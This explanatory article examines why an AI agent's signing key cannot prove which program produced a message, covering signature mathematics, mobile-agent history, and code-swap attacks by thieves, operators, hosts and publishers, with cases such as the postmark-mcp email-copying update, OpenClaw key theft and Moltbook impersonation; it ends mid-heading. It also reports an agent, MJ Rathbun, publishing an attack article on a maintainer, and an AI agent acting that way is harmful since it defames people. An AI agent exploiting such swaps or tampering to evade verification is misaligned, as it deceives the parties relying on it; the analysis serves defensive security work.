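# Why an AI agent's signing key cannot show what code it is running, and what can

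## What is an AI agent made of, and how does it identify itself?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a prompt and stops, an agent works through a task step by step, often without a person approving each step. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists four abilities that set agents apart from earlier generative systems: calling outside tools, running multi-step plans, handing work to other agents and keeping memory across sessions.

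Much of this work involves communication between different organisations' computers. When an agent buys or books something, it deals with software whose owner may never have heard of the agent and needs some way to know whose it is. Usually, the agent signs its messages with a secret key and the other side checks the signature. A valid signature shows that a message was signed with a particular key, but not which program used the key.

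The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. The host is whoever controls the machine the agent runs on. This may be the operator or another party, such as a cloud company that rents out servers. The verifier is the party that must decide whether to rely on a message from the agent.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a control program, which is ordinary software. The program sends the model a description of the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, adds the result to the record, and repeats this until the task ends. The model is a large file of numerical weights together with the software that runs it. In most agents the model produces only text, so whether that text leads to a payment depends on the control program.

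| Part | What it does | Where it usually runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | Calls the model, carries out its choices, enforces fixed rules | A machine the operator owns or rents | The operator, and a host with access to the machine |
| Model | Proposes the next step | The model provider's servers | The model provider |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with each request | Alongside the control program | The operator |
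| Tools | Search, read files, pay, contact other agents | Some locally, many as remote services | The operator for local tools, each service's owner for the rest |
| Memory | Keeps notes and records between steps or sessions | The operator's machine or a remote database | The agent, the operator, and whoever runs the database |
| Host machine | Supplies processor, storage and operating system | The operator's premises or a data centre | The host |

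*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the software a little differently, into modules for profile, memory, planning and action. The profile holds the agent's configuration. In either division, the model is the part that the operator most often does not control. The control program sends text to the model's provider over the internet and gets text back. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that direct access to most model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still requires an API key, a fixed secret string that the caller sends with each request. An operator can instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own hardware.

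An agent is made of several parts, so "which agent is this?" can have several answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Two companies can run the same weights under different system prompts and get quite different behaviour. One configuration can also run as thousands of processes at once. The prompt, persona file, tool list and credentials that make up the configuration can all be changed.

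### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they have the same program by comparing their hashes, which for SHA-256 are 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

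A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The pair supports two operations:

Sign(private key, message) → signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) → yes or no

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature on one message is not valid for any other. The software usually hashes the message first and signs the hash.

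A public key is a number that does not by itself identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to a named owner, such as the domain shop.example. Browsers check the certificate each time they open an encrypted connection, and they accept it because the browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities. The authority may have checked only that the applicant controls the domain.

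An eavesdropper who records an agent's signed greeting on Monday can send it again on Tuesday, and the signature will still verify. Challenge-response prevents this by requiring a signature on a new number each time. Suppose a shop wants to check that it is in contact with an agent whose public key it has on file. The shop sends a large random number that it has never used before. The agent signs a message containing that number and the shop's name, and returns the signature, which the shop checks by running Verify with the key on file. Monday's recording would fail because it covers a different number. Including the shop's name stops a dishonest second shop from forwarding the challenge to the agent and passing off the answer as its own. If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone or something able to use the private key answered just now. Proving identity by showing that one can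 use a private key is called key-based authentication.

### A laptop order

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem of agent identity with a purchase, and a slightly fuller version of it gives each role a name. A small design firm has an agent that buys equipment, with a limit of $1,500 for a laptop. The firm is the operator. It rents a virtual server for the agent from a cloud company, which makes the cloud company the host. The shop runs a sales agent on a machine in its own back office, so the shop is operator and host at once. The order goes like this:

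1. An employee asks the buyer's agent for a laptop.
2. The buyer's agent finds the shop's agent in a directory and contacts it.
3. Each agent checks the other's identity.
4. The shop's agent checks its stock and quotes $1,380.
5. The buyer's agent compares the price with the limit and pays.
6. The shop's agent confirms the order and arranges delivery.

Lin and colleagues list ways that every stage can go wrong: commands from someone who is not the agent's rightful user, a fraudulent shop in the directory, an impostor on either side, a payment above the limit, and a dispute in which neither party has usable records.

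The buyer's agent signs with a private key that the firm generated and stored on the rented server. The firm's administrators can use that key, and so can anyone who breaks into the server. If it is an ordinary rented server, the cloud company technically can too. The firm publishes the matching public key on its website, where the shop looks it up. The server also holds the API key for the model, which runs on the model provider's machines, and the credential for the firm's payment account. The shop keeps its own private key on its own machine.

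A few lines of the control program enforce the $1,500 limit. If the price exceeds the limit, the program does not call the payment tool, whatever the model outputs. An order beyond the agent's authority may lead to a dispute, so the shop has reason to care whether those lines are in force. But it cannot inspect the machine they are on.

### Identity schemes in late 2026

Many agents have no identity of their own. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties for identity purposes, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The other common arrangement is for agents to inherit a person's credentials. The OpenID Foundation group describes assistants at private equity firms that log in to email and document systems with a partner's credentials, and agents at insurance companies that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.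 In both cases, the agent's actions appear in the logs as a person's.

The schemes that do give an agent a separate identity differ mainly in who signs what.

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | Place for evidence about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | What the agent may do, and for whom | The authorisation server | None in an ordinary token |
| A2A agent card | A description of the agent and its address | The operator that publishes the card | No standard field, but room for extensions |
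| Signed web request | Selected parts of one request | The bot's provider | None |
| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Claims about the agent, and the agent's presentation of them | The issuer of the claims, then the agent | Any claim the issuer chooses to make |
| ERC-8004 registration | An entry on a blockchain | The owner of the entry | An optional list of trust methods |

OAuth is the standard that lets one application use an account at another without learning the password. An authorisation server issues a token that permits certain actions for a certain time. The token is commonly a JSON Web Token, a small data file that the server signs without using the agent's own key. In the "on-behalf-of" pattern, the token can name both the user and the agent that acts for the user. A plain token works for whoever holds it, so its lifetime matters. The OpenID Foundation group recommends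 lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, and reports production systems that store tokens valid for four months. For the laptop order, a payment service whose tokens can carry an amount could enforce the $1,500 limit itself, so the limit would no longer depend on the agent's code. The shop would still know nothing about the program that placed the order.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and its specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed path on the operator's domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, network addresses, capabilities, accepted and returned formats, and skills. The version is just text that the operator types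 in. Signing the card is optional. An operator who signs it first puts it into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no stray spaces, so that the operator and the verifier work on identical bytes. The verifier puts the card into the same form, fetches the public key from the address that accompanies the signature, and checks the signature.

In the guide's second part, Ghumare warns that the signature protects the card from tampering but does not show whether the organisation behind the key deserves trust. The card has no field about code because A2A is designed to treat the agent at the other end as opaque, with its tools, memory, model and internal plan hidden.

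Signed web requests, by contrast, let websites recognise the bots that visit them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the method. It is a September 2026 working-group draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, and is not yet a standard. The bot's provider owns the private key and publishes the public key at a web address. Each request carries a signature, a list of what the signature covers, and that address. The website fetches the key and checks the request against it. The identity is the address, so the provider can replace the key and the website will still treat the provider as the same party.

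The draft requires the signature to cover only the name of the website and the address of the keys. Anyone who observes such a signature can attach it to another request to the same site until it expires (the recommended maximum is 24 hours). The signature doesn't cover the body of the request unless the bot adds a hash of the body and signs that too. If the buyer's agent sent its order with only the minimum signature, the model and price of the laptop would be unsigned. For more assurance, a website can refuse a request and demand a signature over a fresh number, which is challenge-response again. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature proves only that a holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts. The website must still judge who operates the agent, whether it is benign and whether anyone authorised the request.

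*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a companion draft, lets a provider publish more about its bot, including contact details, its purpose, the rate of requests to expect and the content it looks for. The provider fills in these fields, all of which are optional, and none holds evidence about the bot's code.

A decentralised identifier is a globally unique name that needs no central registration authority. Its holder can prove control of it cryptographically. It is usually used with verifiable credentials, which are claims signed by an issuer. For example, the design firm's bank might issue a credential stating that the firm's agent may spend up to $1,500. The agent presents the credential to the shop under its own signature. The shop looks up the bank's and the agent's public keys in a registry and checks both signatures. An issuer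 could also sign a claim that gives the hash of the agent's program. The shop would then be relying on the issuer's statement of what the program was on the day of issue.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a set of agent registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The proposal is still a draft, but according to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, it has been in use on the main Ethereum network since 29 January 2026. In a later version of the text, on Ethereum's specification site, registering an agent creates a token. The token's owner controls the agent's registry entry, signs the transactions that change it, and can transfer it, along with the agent's identity, to someone else. The agent's payment wallet must also sign a message of consent, according to the storage company Pinata's documentation. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes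 a related standard, ERC-8128, under which the agent signs each web request with its Ethereum key.

ERC-8004 comes closest to providing for evidence about code. The file that describes an agent has an optional supportedTrust field, and one of its sample values is "tee-attestation". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area that can produce a signed report of the code loaded into it. The first draft by De Rossi and colleagues put a similar label in the A2A agent card, as an extension. In both places the label only indicates that such reports exist, and the verifier has to obtain and check one by other means. Most agents list only "reputation", according to Pinata.

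The proposal does include a registry for the checks, where an independent validator could rerun a job or examine a TEE's report and record a score from 0 to 100. Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, reports that this registry went back for rework with TEE developers and is not part of the official main-network deployment. For now, teams that want validation have to arrange it with a particular provider. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread also objected that the agent's signature does not cover the language model, and that an agent can behave very differently when its operator changes the model. This objection applies to A2A as well.

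## Why does a valid signature not show which program made it?

To check the laptop order, the shop needs the order, its signature and the firm's public key. None of these describes the program that placed the order, so the result of the check cannot depend on that program. A single equation shows this for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme.

### What the check computes

Ed25519 uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of number pairs with its own rule for addition. Adding n copies of a point B together gives another point, written n·B. This is quick to compute even when n is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find n from n·B. The standard fixes one point B for everybody.

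A private key is 32 random bytes. Hashing it yields a secret number s and a further secret string, and the public key is the point A = s·B. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, give the procedure for signing a message M. In outline:

1. Hash the secret string together with M to get a number r, and compute the point R = r·B.
2. Hash R, A and M together to get a number k = H(R, A, M).
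3. Compute S = r + k·s, keeping only the remainder modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (R, S), 64 bytes in all.

The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that

S·B = R + H(R, A, M)·A

A correctly made signature passes because S·B = (r + k·s)·B = r·B + k·(s·B) = R + k·A. Taking the remainder in step 3 does not change the result, because multiplying B by the prime gives zero.

R and S come from the signature, A is the public key, M is the message, and the standard defines B and the hash function H. None of these terms refers to a program. The signing procedure doesn't refer to one either, since its only inputs are the private key and the message.

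### Two programs, one key

Let P be the firm's approved control program, and P′ a copy without the lines that enforce the $1,500 limit. Both can read the private key file on the rented server. If the shop's price is $1,380, P and P′ may send exactly the same order. Their signatures will then match in all 64 bytes, because Ed25519 derives r from the key and the message instead of drawing a random number. Some other schemes add randomness, but the shop couldn't learn anything about the program from a random number either.

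If the price is $2,400, P refuses and P′ orders, and the signature on that order is just as valid. For every message M, and whichever program calls Sign,

Verify(public key, M, Sign(private key, M)) → yes

So P′ can sign anything that P could sign, and also things that P never would.

Putting the hash of P into the order does not solve this, because P′ can put the same hash there. One variant of Ed25519 accepts a context string of up to 255 bytes alongside the message, and the check fails unless signer and verifier use the same string. The string is long enough to hold the hash of P, but P′ can supply that hash too.

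Ed25519 is designed to stop anyone without the private key from signing, and whoever runs P′ has the key, so none of this is a flaw in Ed25519. Cryptographers call this guarantee unforgeability, and they require it to hold even against someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing. The best known attacks on Ed25519 using ordinary computers need about 2^128 operations, though Josefsson and Liusvaara note that a large enough quantum computer would break it.

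Written out, the two claims look like this:

- *Unforgeability:* if the signature on M is valid, something with access to the private key signed M.
- *What the shop would like to know:* if the signature on M is valid, P produced M.

To conclude from unforgeability that P produced the message, the shop must also assume that only P can use the key and that P signs only messages it has produced itself, but the signature establishes neither.

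### What if the verifier knows the program?

A shop that knew the rules in P could sometimes tell that an order did not come from P. If P does not place orders above $1,500, it cannot have produced an order for $2,400 signed with the firm's key. The shop would infer this from the content of the order and its knowledge of P, because the signature shows only whose key was used.

If the shop had the full code of P and all its inputs, it could run P itself and compare the result with the order. The inputs include the employee's request, the system prompt, and every reply from the tools and the model. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which is why *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines the core of an agent as a probabilistic function. The firm would therefore have to record the model's replies so that the shop could feed the same ones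 to P. But the shop would then be relying on that record, and a firm that can swap the program can also edit the record. The firm also has a reason to object, because the shop would learn from the inputs that the firm was prepared to pay $1,500.

Even a perfect match shows only that P would have produced this order, not that P did. The difference may not matter if the shop cares only about the order, but it does matter if the program also had access to something confidential, such as the shop's trade price list, because P′ could send the same order and keep a copy of the list.

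Some systems have several machines repeat a computation, or repeat it only when somebody disputes the result. This spares each verifier the work, but the verifier must then rely on more than the signature. Grigor and colleagues point out that such systems depend on a majority of the machines being honest or on cheating being too expensive.

### The premise and two ways around it

The argument assumes only that use of the key does not depend on which program requests the signature. This is true of a key in an ordinary file, because any program with permission to read the file can use the key, and Sign has no input for the caller's identity.

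The premise becomes false if the key is confined to P. Something outside the signature scheme, such as the operating system or a chip, would have to deny the key to every other program. There must be no spare copy, because P′ could sign with a backup. P must also not sign whatever other programs send it, or P′ could get its signatures from P. If all this holds, unforgeability implies that a valid signature came from P. The shop still needs separate evidence of how the key is kept, because a confined key and a key in an ordinary file produce identical signatures.

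The alternative is to leave the key where it is and prove the execution itself, by attaching to each message evidence that P, run on certain inputs, gave this output. A thief with the key could sign an order from P′ but could not produce the matching evidence. The signature would still be needed, because if P is a published program, anyone can run it and obtain a valid proof, and only the key connects a particular run to the design firm.

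### The same problem before AI agents

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) addresses a version of this problem with a theory of principals, which are the people, machines, keys and programs to which a computer can attribute a statement. A principal X "speaks for" a principal Y if a statement from X justifies acting as though Y had made it. A public key speaks for whoever knows the matching private key.

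In the theory, programs have no permanent secret keys of their own. When a machine N loads a program, it computes the program's digest D, which is a hash, and the program's statements then count as coming from "N as D". A file server could therefore admit N while it is running an approved database and refuse it when it is running something else. But N itself gives the program the right to speak as N running D, so everyone else has to trust N to report D truthfully, as Lampson and colleagues acknowledged.

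They also saw that keys need protecting from programs. In their design, a machine proves its identity with a long-term private key. As it starts up, it uses this key to certify a new key for the operating system it is about to run. If the operating system could read the long-term key, it could impersonate any other system the machine could start. They therefore called for hardware that makes the long-term key readable when the machine resets and can then hide it until the next reset. This confines the key to one program, the small piece of code that starts the machine.

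In the 1990s, many researchers expected agents to move between computers. A mobile agent would pause on its owner's computer, move to a shop's server, compare prices there and move on to the next shop. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, defined an agent as a program able to exercise a person's or organisation's authority and work autonomously toward a goal. That definition still fits quite well today. They warned that a change to an agent's code could turn a trusted agent into a malicious one, and that the machines it visited could make such a change.

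This became known as the malicious-host problem. In *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003), Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle surveyed a decade of attempts to solve it. They assumed that a host completely controls an agent and that nobody can stop the host from attacking, so a defence could at best make the attack useless or reveal it afterwards. They also noted that a signature on the agent's code identifies the owner but does not show that the owner meant to send the agent to that host at that moment.

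*Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Sander and Tschudin, 1998) challenged the common view that an agent needs tamper-resistant hardware to keep a signing key secret from its host. It proposed a software method in which the host receives an encrypted version of a function that it can run but not read. If the function includes the signing step, the host can obtain signed results without ever seeing the key. According to Zwierko and Kotulski's *Security of mobile agents*, the difficulty was finding encryption methods that work for arbitrary functions. The known methods covered polynomials and rational functions, which are much simpler than a program such as a shopping agent. The host also supplies the inputs, so it can still choose what the function works on.

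Giovanni Vigna's execution traces were a way to check how an agent had run. Each host logged the agent's steps and handed over a hash of the log. An owner who became suspicious could ask for the log and check whether the agent's code could have taken those steps. Zwierko and Kotulski objected that the logs were large and numerous, and that nobody would look at them until a result seemed odd.

They define an agent as keeping its integrity if its owner can detect any unauthorised modification. This suits the earlier problem of an owner who distrusts the host, but doesn't help a shop that distrusts the owner, which is the newer problem. A firm that deletes its own agent's spending limit has authorised the modification, so the agent still meets the definition.

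AI agents mostly stay on one server, but the party that wants assurance is now often at the other end of the connection. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues contrasted "who holds the key" with "what code is running" and called the difference a semantic gap. In their appendix's example, an adversary with a stolen key runs a malicious program and signs its output, and the signature check succeeds. An operator can do the same with its own key. That same month, Grigor and colleagues distinguished authenticating who runs a program from authenticating what was executed. They treat the host as the main adversary and observe that code signing ties a program to its publisher before it runs but offers no assurance about what happens afterwards.

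### Is it enough to know who is responsible?

There is a good case for not worrying about which program made a signature. People invented signatures to identify a responsible party, and a company that signs an order owes the money however it reached the decision. On this view, the shop should ask who will pay if something goes wrong and leave the software to the firm.

Lin and colleagues make part of the case themselves. They argue that an agent cannot be liable, because AI has no legal personality, and that it should act as a tool bound to a person or organisation, to whom the law of agency attributes its actions. Claessens and colleagues describe an older proposal for "soft security", in which participants police one another through reputation. Its supporters thought it more robust than technical barriers, which attackers often get past. A participant must still authenticate the other party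 before looking up its reputation, and a key is enough for that.

How well this works depends on who is behind the key. The design firm is a known company with an address and a bank account. If its contract with the shop makes it liable for every order under its key, the firm must pay for a $2,400 order whether it was placed by P′, an administrator, or a thief who broke into the server. The firm is also liable if P itself has a bug, or if a misleading web page fools the model into ordering the wrong laptop. Evidence about code would not protect the shop in those cases. For ordinary purchases from a solvent company, the shop has little reason to ask about code.

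However, the contract has to exist and be clear. Claessens and colleagues left it to the law to settle how far users are responsible for tasks they delegate to an agent, and pointed out that users might deny having sent an agent or refuse to honour its payments. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that in 2026 most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and that chains of agents delegating to one another rarely have explicitly assigned accountability. Confusion inside the firm need not hurt the shop if the firm as a whole is bound, but unclear responsibility becomes the shop's problem when the order arrives through three agents, each with a different operator. A contract also offers little protection against harm that nobody notices. If the agent was supposed to delete the shop's trade price list and didn't, the shop may never find out that it has a claim.

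An anonymous operator takes away the option of suing. Suppose the agent is an entry on a blockchain whose owner is known only by an account number. What remains is reputation, and reputation works only while the key is worth more to the operator than the proceeds of abusing it. If one dishonest act would bring in G, the operator's future profits under the key are worth V, and the chance of being caught is q, then cheating pays whenever

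G > q·V

An agent with a spotless record of small jobs might have a V of $5,000. A client who trusts it with $40,000 gives the operator a reason to cheat even if detection is certain. A deposit that the operator forfeits for misconduct would add to V, but somebody has to decide what counts as misconduct. Code substitution also makes the record less useful, because the operator can build it with P and then switch to P′. Evidence about the program adds a good deal here because it gives the client a reason for trust that does not depend on the operator's incentives.

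Accountability is least adequate when an agent is offered as independent of its operator. Grigor and colleagues mention agents presented as neutral arbitrators, portfolio managers and even chief executives, and argue that their autonomy is only nominal if the host can override or impersonate them. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for profit. Suppose an agent settles disputes between buyers and sellers by published rules. Both sides accept its rulings because no person is supposed to be picking the winner. But a signature made with the operator's key is equally valid whether the program applied the rules or the operator typed the answer.

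The losing side could sue the operator for misrepresentation if it knows who the operator is. To win, it would probably have to prove that the advertised program did not make the ruling, and the signature would not help prove this. Making the operator liable for the agent's bad rulings would also give the operator a strong reason to keep a way of overriding the agent.

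## How is code swapped behind a valid key, and where has it happened?

Four parties can change the program behind a valid key: a thief with a copy of the key, the agent's operator, the host of its machine, and the publisher of its software. They have different access, and issuing a new key stops only some of them.

| Who makes the swap | Access it relies on | What it does | Would a new key stop it? |
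|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A copy of the private key | Runs another program elsewhere under the agent's identity | Yes, once verifiers reject the old key |
| Operator | Its ordinary control of the agent | Replaces the program, or answers by hand | No, the operator controls the new key too |
| Host | Its ordinary control of the machine | Alters the program or its inputs, or uses the key directly | Not while the agent and its key stay on that machine |
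| Publisher, or an intruder in its release process | The ability to issue updates | Ships a changed version under the old name | No, the changed program would sign with the new key |

### Four attacks on the laptop order

As before, P is the buyer's approved control program, which enforces the $1,500 limit, and P′ is a changed copy.

The thief breaks into the firm's rented server and copies the private key and the credential for the payment account. The firm's own agent keeps running. On another machine, the thief runs P′ without the limit and orders a $2,400 laptop for delivery to a different address. The shop sends a random number. P′ signs it together with the shop's name, then signs the order, and the shop checks both signatures with the public key on the firm's website. Both are valid because a copied key works like the original. The firm loses $2,400 unless it can disown the order,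 in which case the shop may bear the loss. Someone at the firm will probably notice the charge. The firm can then publish a new public key and tell its suppliers to reject the old one, which makes the thief's copy useless.

An operator can cheat with its own key. Suppose the shop advertises a sales agent that quotes everybody the list price, and a trade association has reviewed the program and confirmed that it does. After the review, the shop's owner installs a version that raises the price whenever a request hints at a generous budget. The design firm's agent asks for a laptop with a list price of $1,380 and receives a signed quote for $1,480. It checks the quote against the shop's published key, and the signature verifies because the shop signed it. The price is within the limit, so the firm's agent pays, and the firm loses $100. To find out, the firm would need to see what another customer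 paid. The owner could also have skipped the program and typed the quotes by hand.

A dishonest employee of the cloud company hosting the agent could alter P to ignore every shop except one that pays the employee a commission. The agent then orders the laptop from that shop for $1,480. The altered program reads the key file just as P did, so the signature on the order verifies. The firm again pays $100 too much, but this time the shop checking the signature profits from the swap, so it has no reason to investigate.

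The employee could get the same result without changing P, by deleting the other shops' offers after they reach the server. Grigor and colleagues assume that a malicious host may replace models, tamper with inputs, and fabricate or hold back outputs. Because the model's replies vary, a host could also run P ten times and send the shop only the order that suits it best. That order would be a genuine output of P, and a proof of how P produced it would not reveal anything about the other nine. Grigor and colleagues exclude this kind of selection from their system's guarantees.

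To illustrate the publisher's attack, suppose the firm bought P from a small software company and lets it update automatically. One update adds a line that sends a copy of every order, including the payment details, to an outside address. The shop still receives a correct order signed with the firm's key, so the check passes. The attack harms the firm and every other customer that installed the update, and neither the firm nor the cloud company knows that anything has changed. The publisher may be dishonest, or an intruder may have broken into its release system. Customers cannot easily tell which, because in both cases the update arrives through the usual channel under the usual name.

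### Why key theft is not the basic case

Lin and colleagues begin their description of the attack with a compromised key, which is the easiest version to picture and may well be the most common. But code substitution does not always result from careless key storage, so the firm cannot fully solve the problem by guarding the key better and replacing it after a leak.

An operator or host can swap the code even if no key leaks. Whoever controls the agent's machine uses the key already on it, so there is no break-in to discover and no leaked key to revoke.

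A thief who has copied the key can, much like an operator, choose a program and have it sign. If the shop could demand evidence about the program itself, it would catch either of them running P′. A chip that never releases the key stops a thief from copying it, but the operator can still connect a different program to the chip. The defence that Lin and colleagues propose is broader than the attack they describe, because it makes the program part of the agent's identity and would reject P′ whoever ran it.

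A known company that must honour its orders has little to gain by removing its own agent's spending limit, so none of this makes the operator the more likely culprit.

### Changing only one part

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) lists attacks in which only part of an agent changes and its credentials stay valid. An attacker might replace the certified model with a fine-tuned copy (one given further training), or replace a tool's code while keeping its name and version number. The agent might also gain an extra tool after it is approved.

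If P stays as the firm approved it and only the model changes, P still enforces the $1,500 limit, but a cheaper model may misread the specification and choose a laptop with too little memory. The provider can swap the model on its own servers without telling the firm, which is why researchers audit paid model services for substitutions. A change to the system prompt can be a single added sentence, such as an instruction to favour one shop when prices are close.

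Someone who replaces the payment tool can get around the limit. P checks that the price of $1,380 is within the limit and passes the amount to the tool, but the replacement can charge the firm's account $2,400. P has still run as written, and its hash would match the approved one.

An agent called MJ Rathbun shows how easily an operator can change models. It published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after the project rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and said they had rotated between several AI models while the agent kept its own accounts. Other people saw one continuous identity. In a statement Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator also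 denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and said most instructions to the agent were five to ten words long. Nobody can check any of this from the agent's accounts.

Intruders can also make partial swaps. In a security test, SRLabs used exposed administrator credentials to enter an AI assistant's control panel, where it could change the assistant's persona, model parameters and behavioural settings. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a flaw called MCPoison in a programming tool that asked its user to approve a configuration once and then recognised it by name. An attacker could edit the configuration after approval, and the tool would still trust it.

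### What has happened in practice

As of December 2026, no public case shows the full attack, in which two agents authenticate each other and one accepts the other's signature while the other runs substituted code. The laptop order that Lin and colleagues describe is hypothetical. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because few agents have their own keys and the signature check gives the same result after a successful swap. Each documented case contains only part of the attack.

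#### A changed update: postmark-mcp

The best-documented swap was in a tool called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. It was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools; an MCP server is a program that provides those tools. Developers downloaded postmark-mcp from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

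According to the security company Koi, the package's first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The developer's npm account and the package name remained valid, and the emails still went out with the user's authority. An assistant using the package would have received the usual confirmation that its email had been sent. Koi discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version's behaviour. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

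The number of people it harmed is much less certain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were losing a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total. It also dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, which does not fit Koi's description of a tool that had earned trust over months. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days.

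Koi believes that the developer made the change, partly because the outside address seemed to belong to another of his projects. He did not answer Koi's questions, and he deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. His motive is unknown. Postmark states that it had never published its MCP server on npm, so users who trusted the package's name were mistaken about its publisher even before the code changed.

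Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog's account of a related attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromised version passed that authority to a separate agent they had never evaluated or configured.

#### A stolen key: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a framework for personal agents that can read files, install add-ons called skills and run commands on the user's computer. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's configuration folder. The stolen files included the private key the user's device used for pairing and signing, and a token for connecting to the agent.

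The thief probably wasn't looking for an agent. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was likely a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program in use since late 2018. The malware collected files by extension and folder name, and OpenClaw's folder happened to match.

The key would have stayed valid until its owner replaced it. Hudson Rock says a thief could sign messages as the victim's device and might get past checks meant to admit only trusted devices. The malware also took the files that define the agent's personality and hold its memory, which would help someone run a convincing copy of the agent. But Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone used the key, so a code swap is only a possibility in this case.

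#### People posting as agents: Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, was meant for AI agents only. Each agent had an API key, and the site attributed any post sent with that key to the agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes these keys as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Like a signing key, an API key does not identify the program that uses it.

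Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the cloud security firm's researchers found within minutes that anyone could read Moltbook's database. It held the API keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. The researchers also changed an existing post to show that they could. Wiz first contacted the site on 31 January at 21:48 UTC, and the site finished its repairs at 01:00 the next morning. Wiz does not report that anyone else used the exposed keys.

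A second weakness required no leak. An account's owner could write a post by hand and send it with the account's own key, and Moltbook did not check whether an AI was involved. The key was genuine and its rightful holder was using it, but a person or a simple script had replaced the expected agent. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* mentions that Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tested whether a human could pose as an agent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a puzzle that agents had to solve before posting, which a person could solve by hand or with a language model. It also identifies two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

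How many posts were really the work of people? Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from timing. Agents built with OpenClaw wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt one at any moment. For each account, Li calculated a coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

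A 44-hour shutdown allowed a check of the method, because every owner had to reconnect their agent afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, against 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that the irregular accounts had attentive owners, but weaker evidence that the owners decided what to post. The content of the posts does not strengthen it, since Li found no association between timing and features such as promotional language. An agent may also post irregularly because it reacts to events, and a person can post on a schedule. The method gives some information about Moltbook's accounts as a whole but cannot show who or what wrote a particular post.

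Moltbook is also a loose example of code substitution because nobody had specified which program an account should run. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". Readers expected some kind of agent to be running each account, but the key could not show that one was.

#### Developers accused of posing as their own agents

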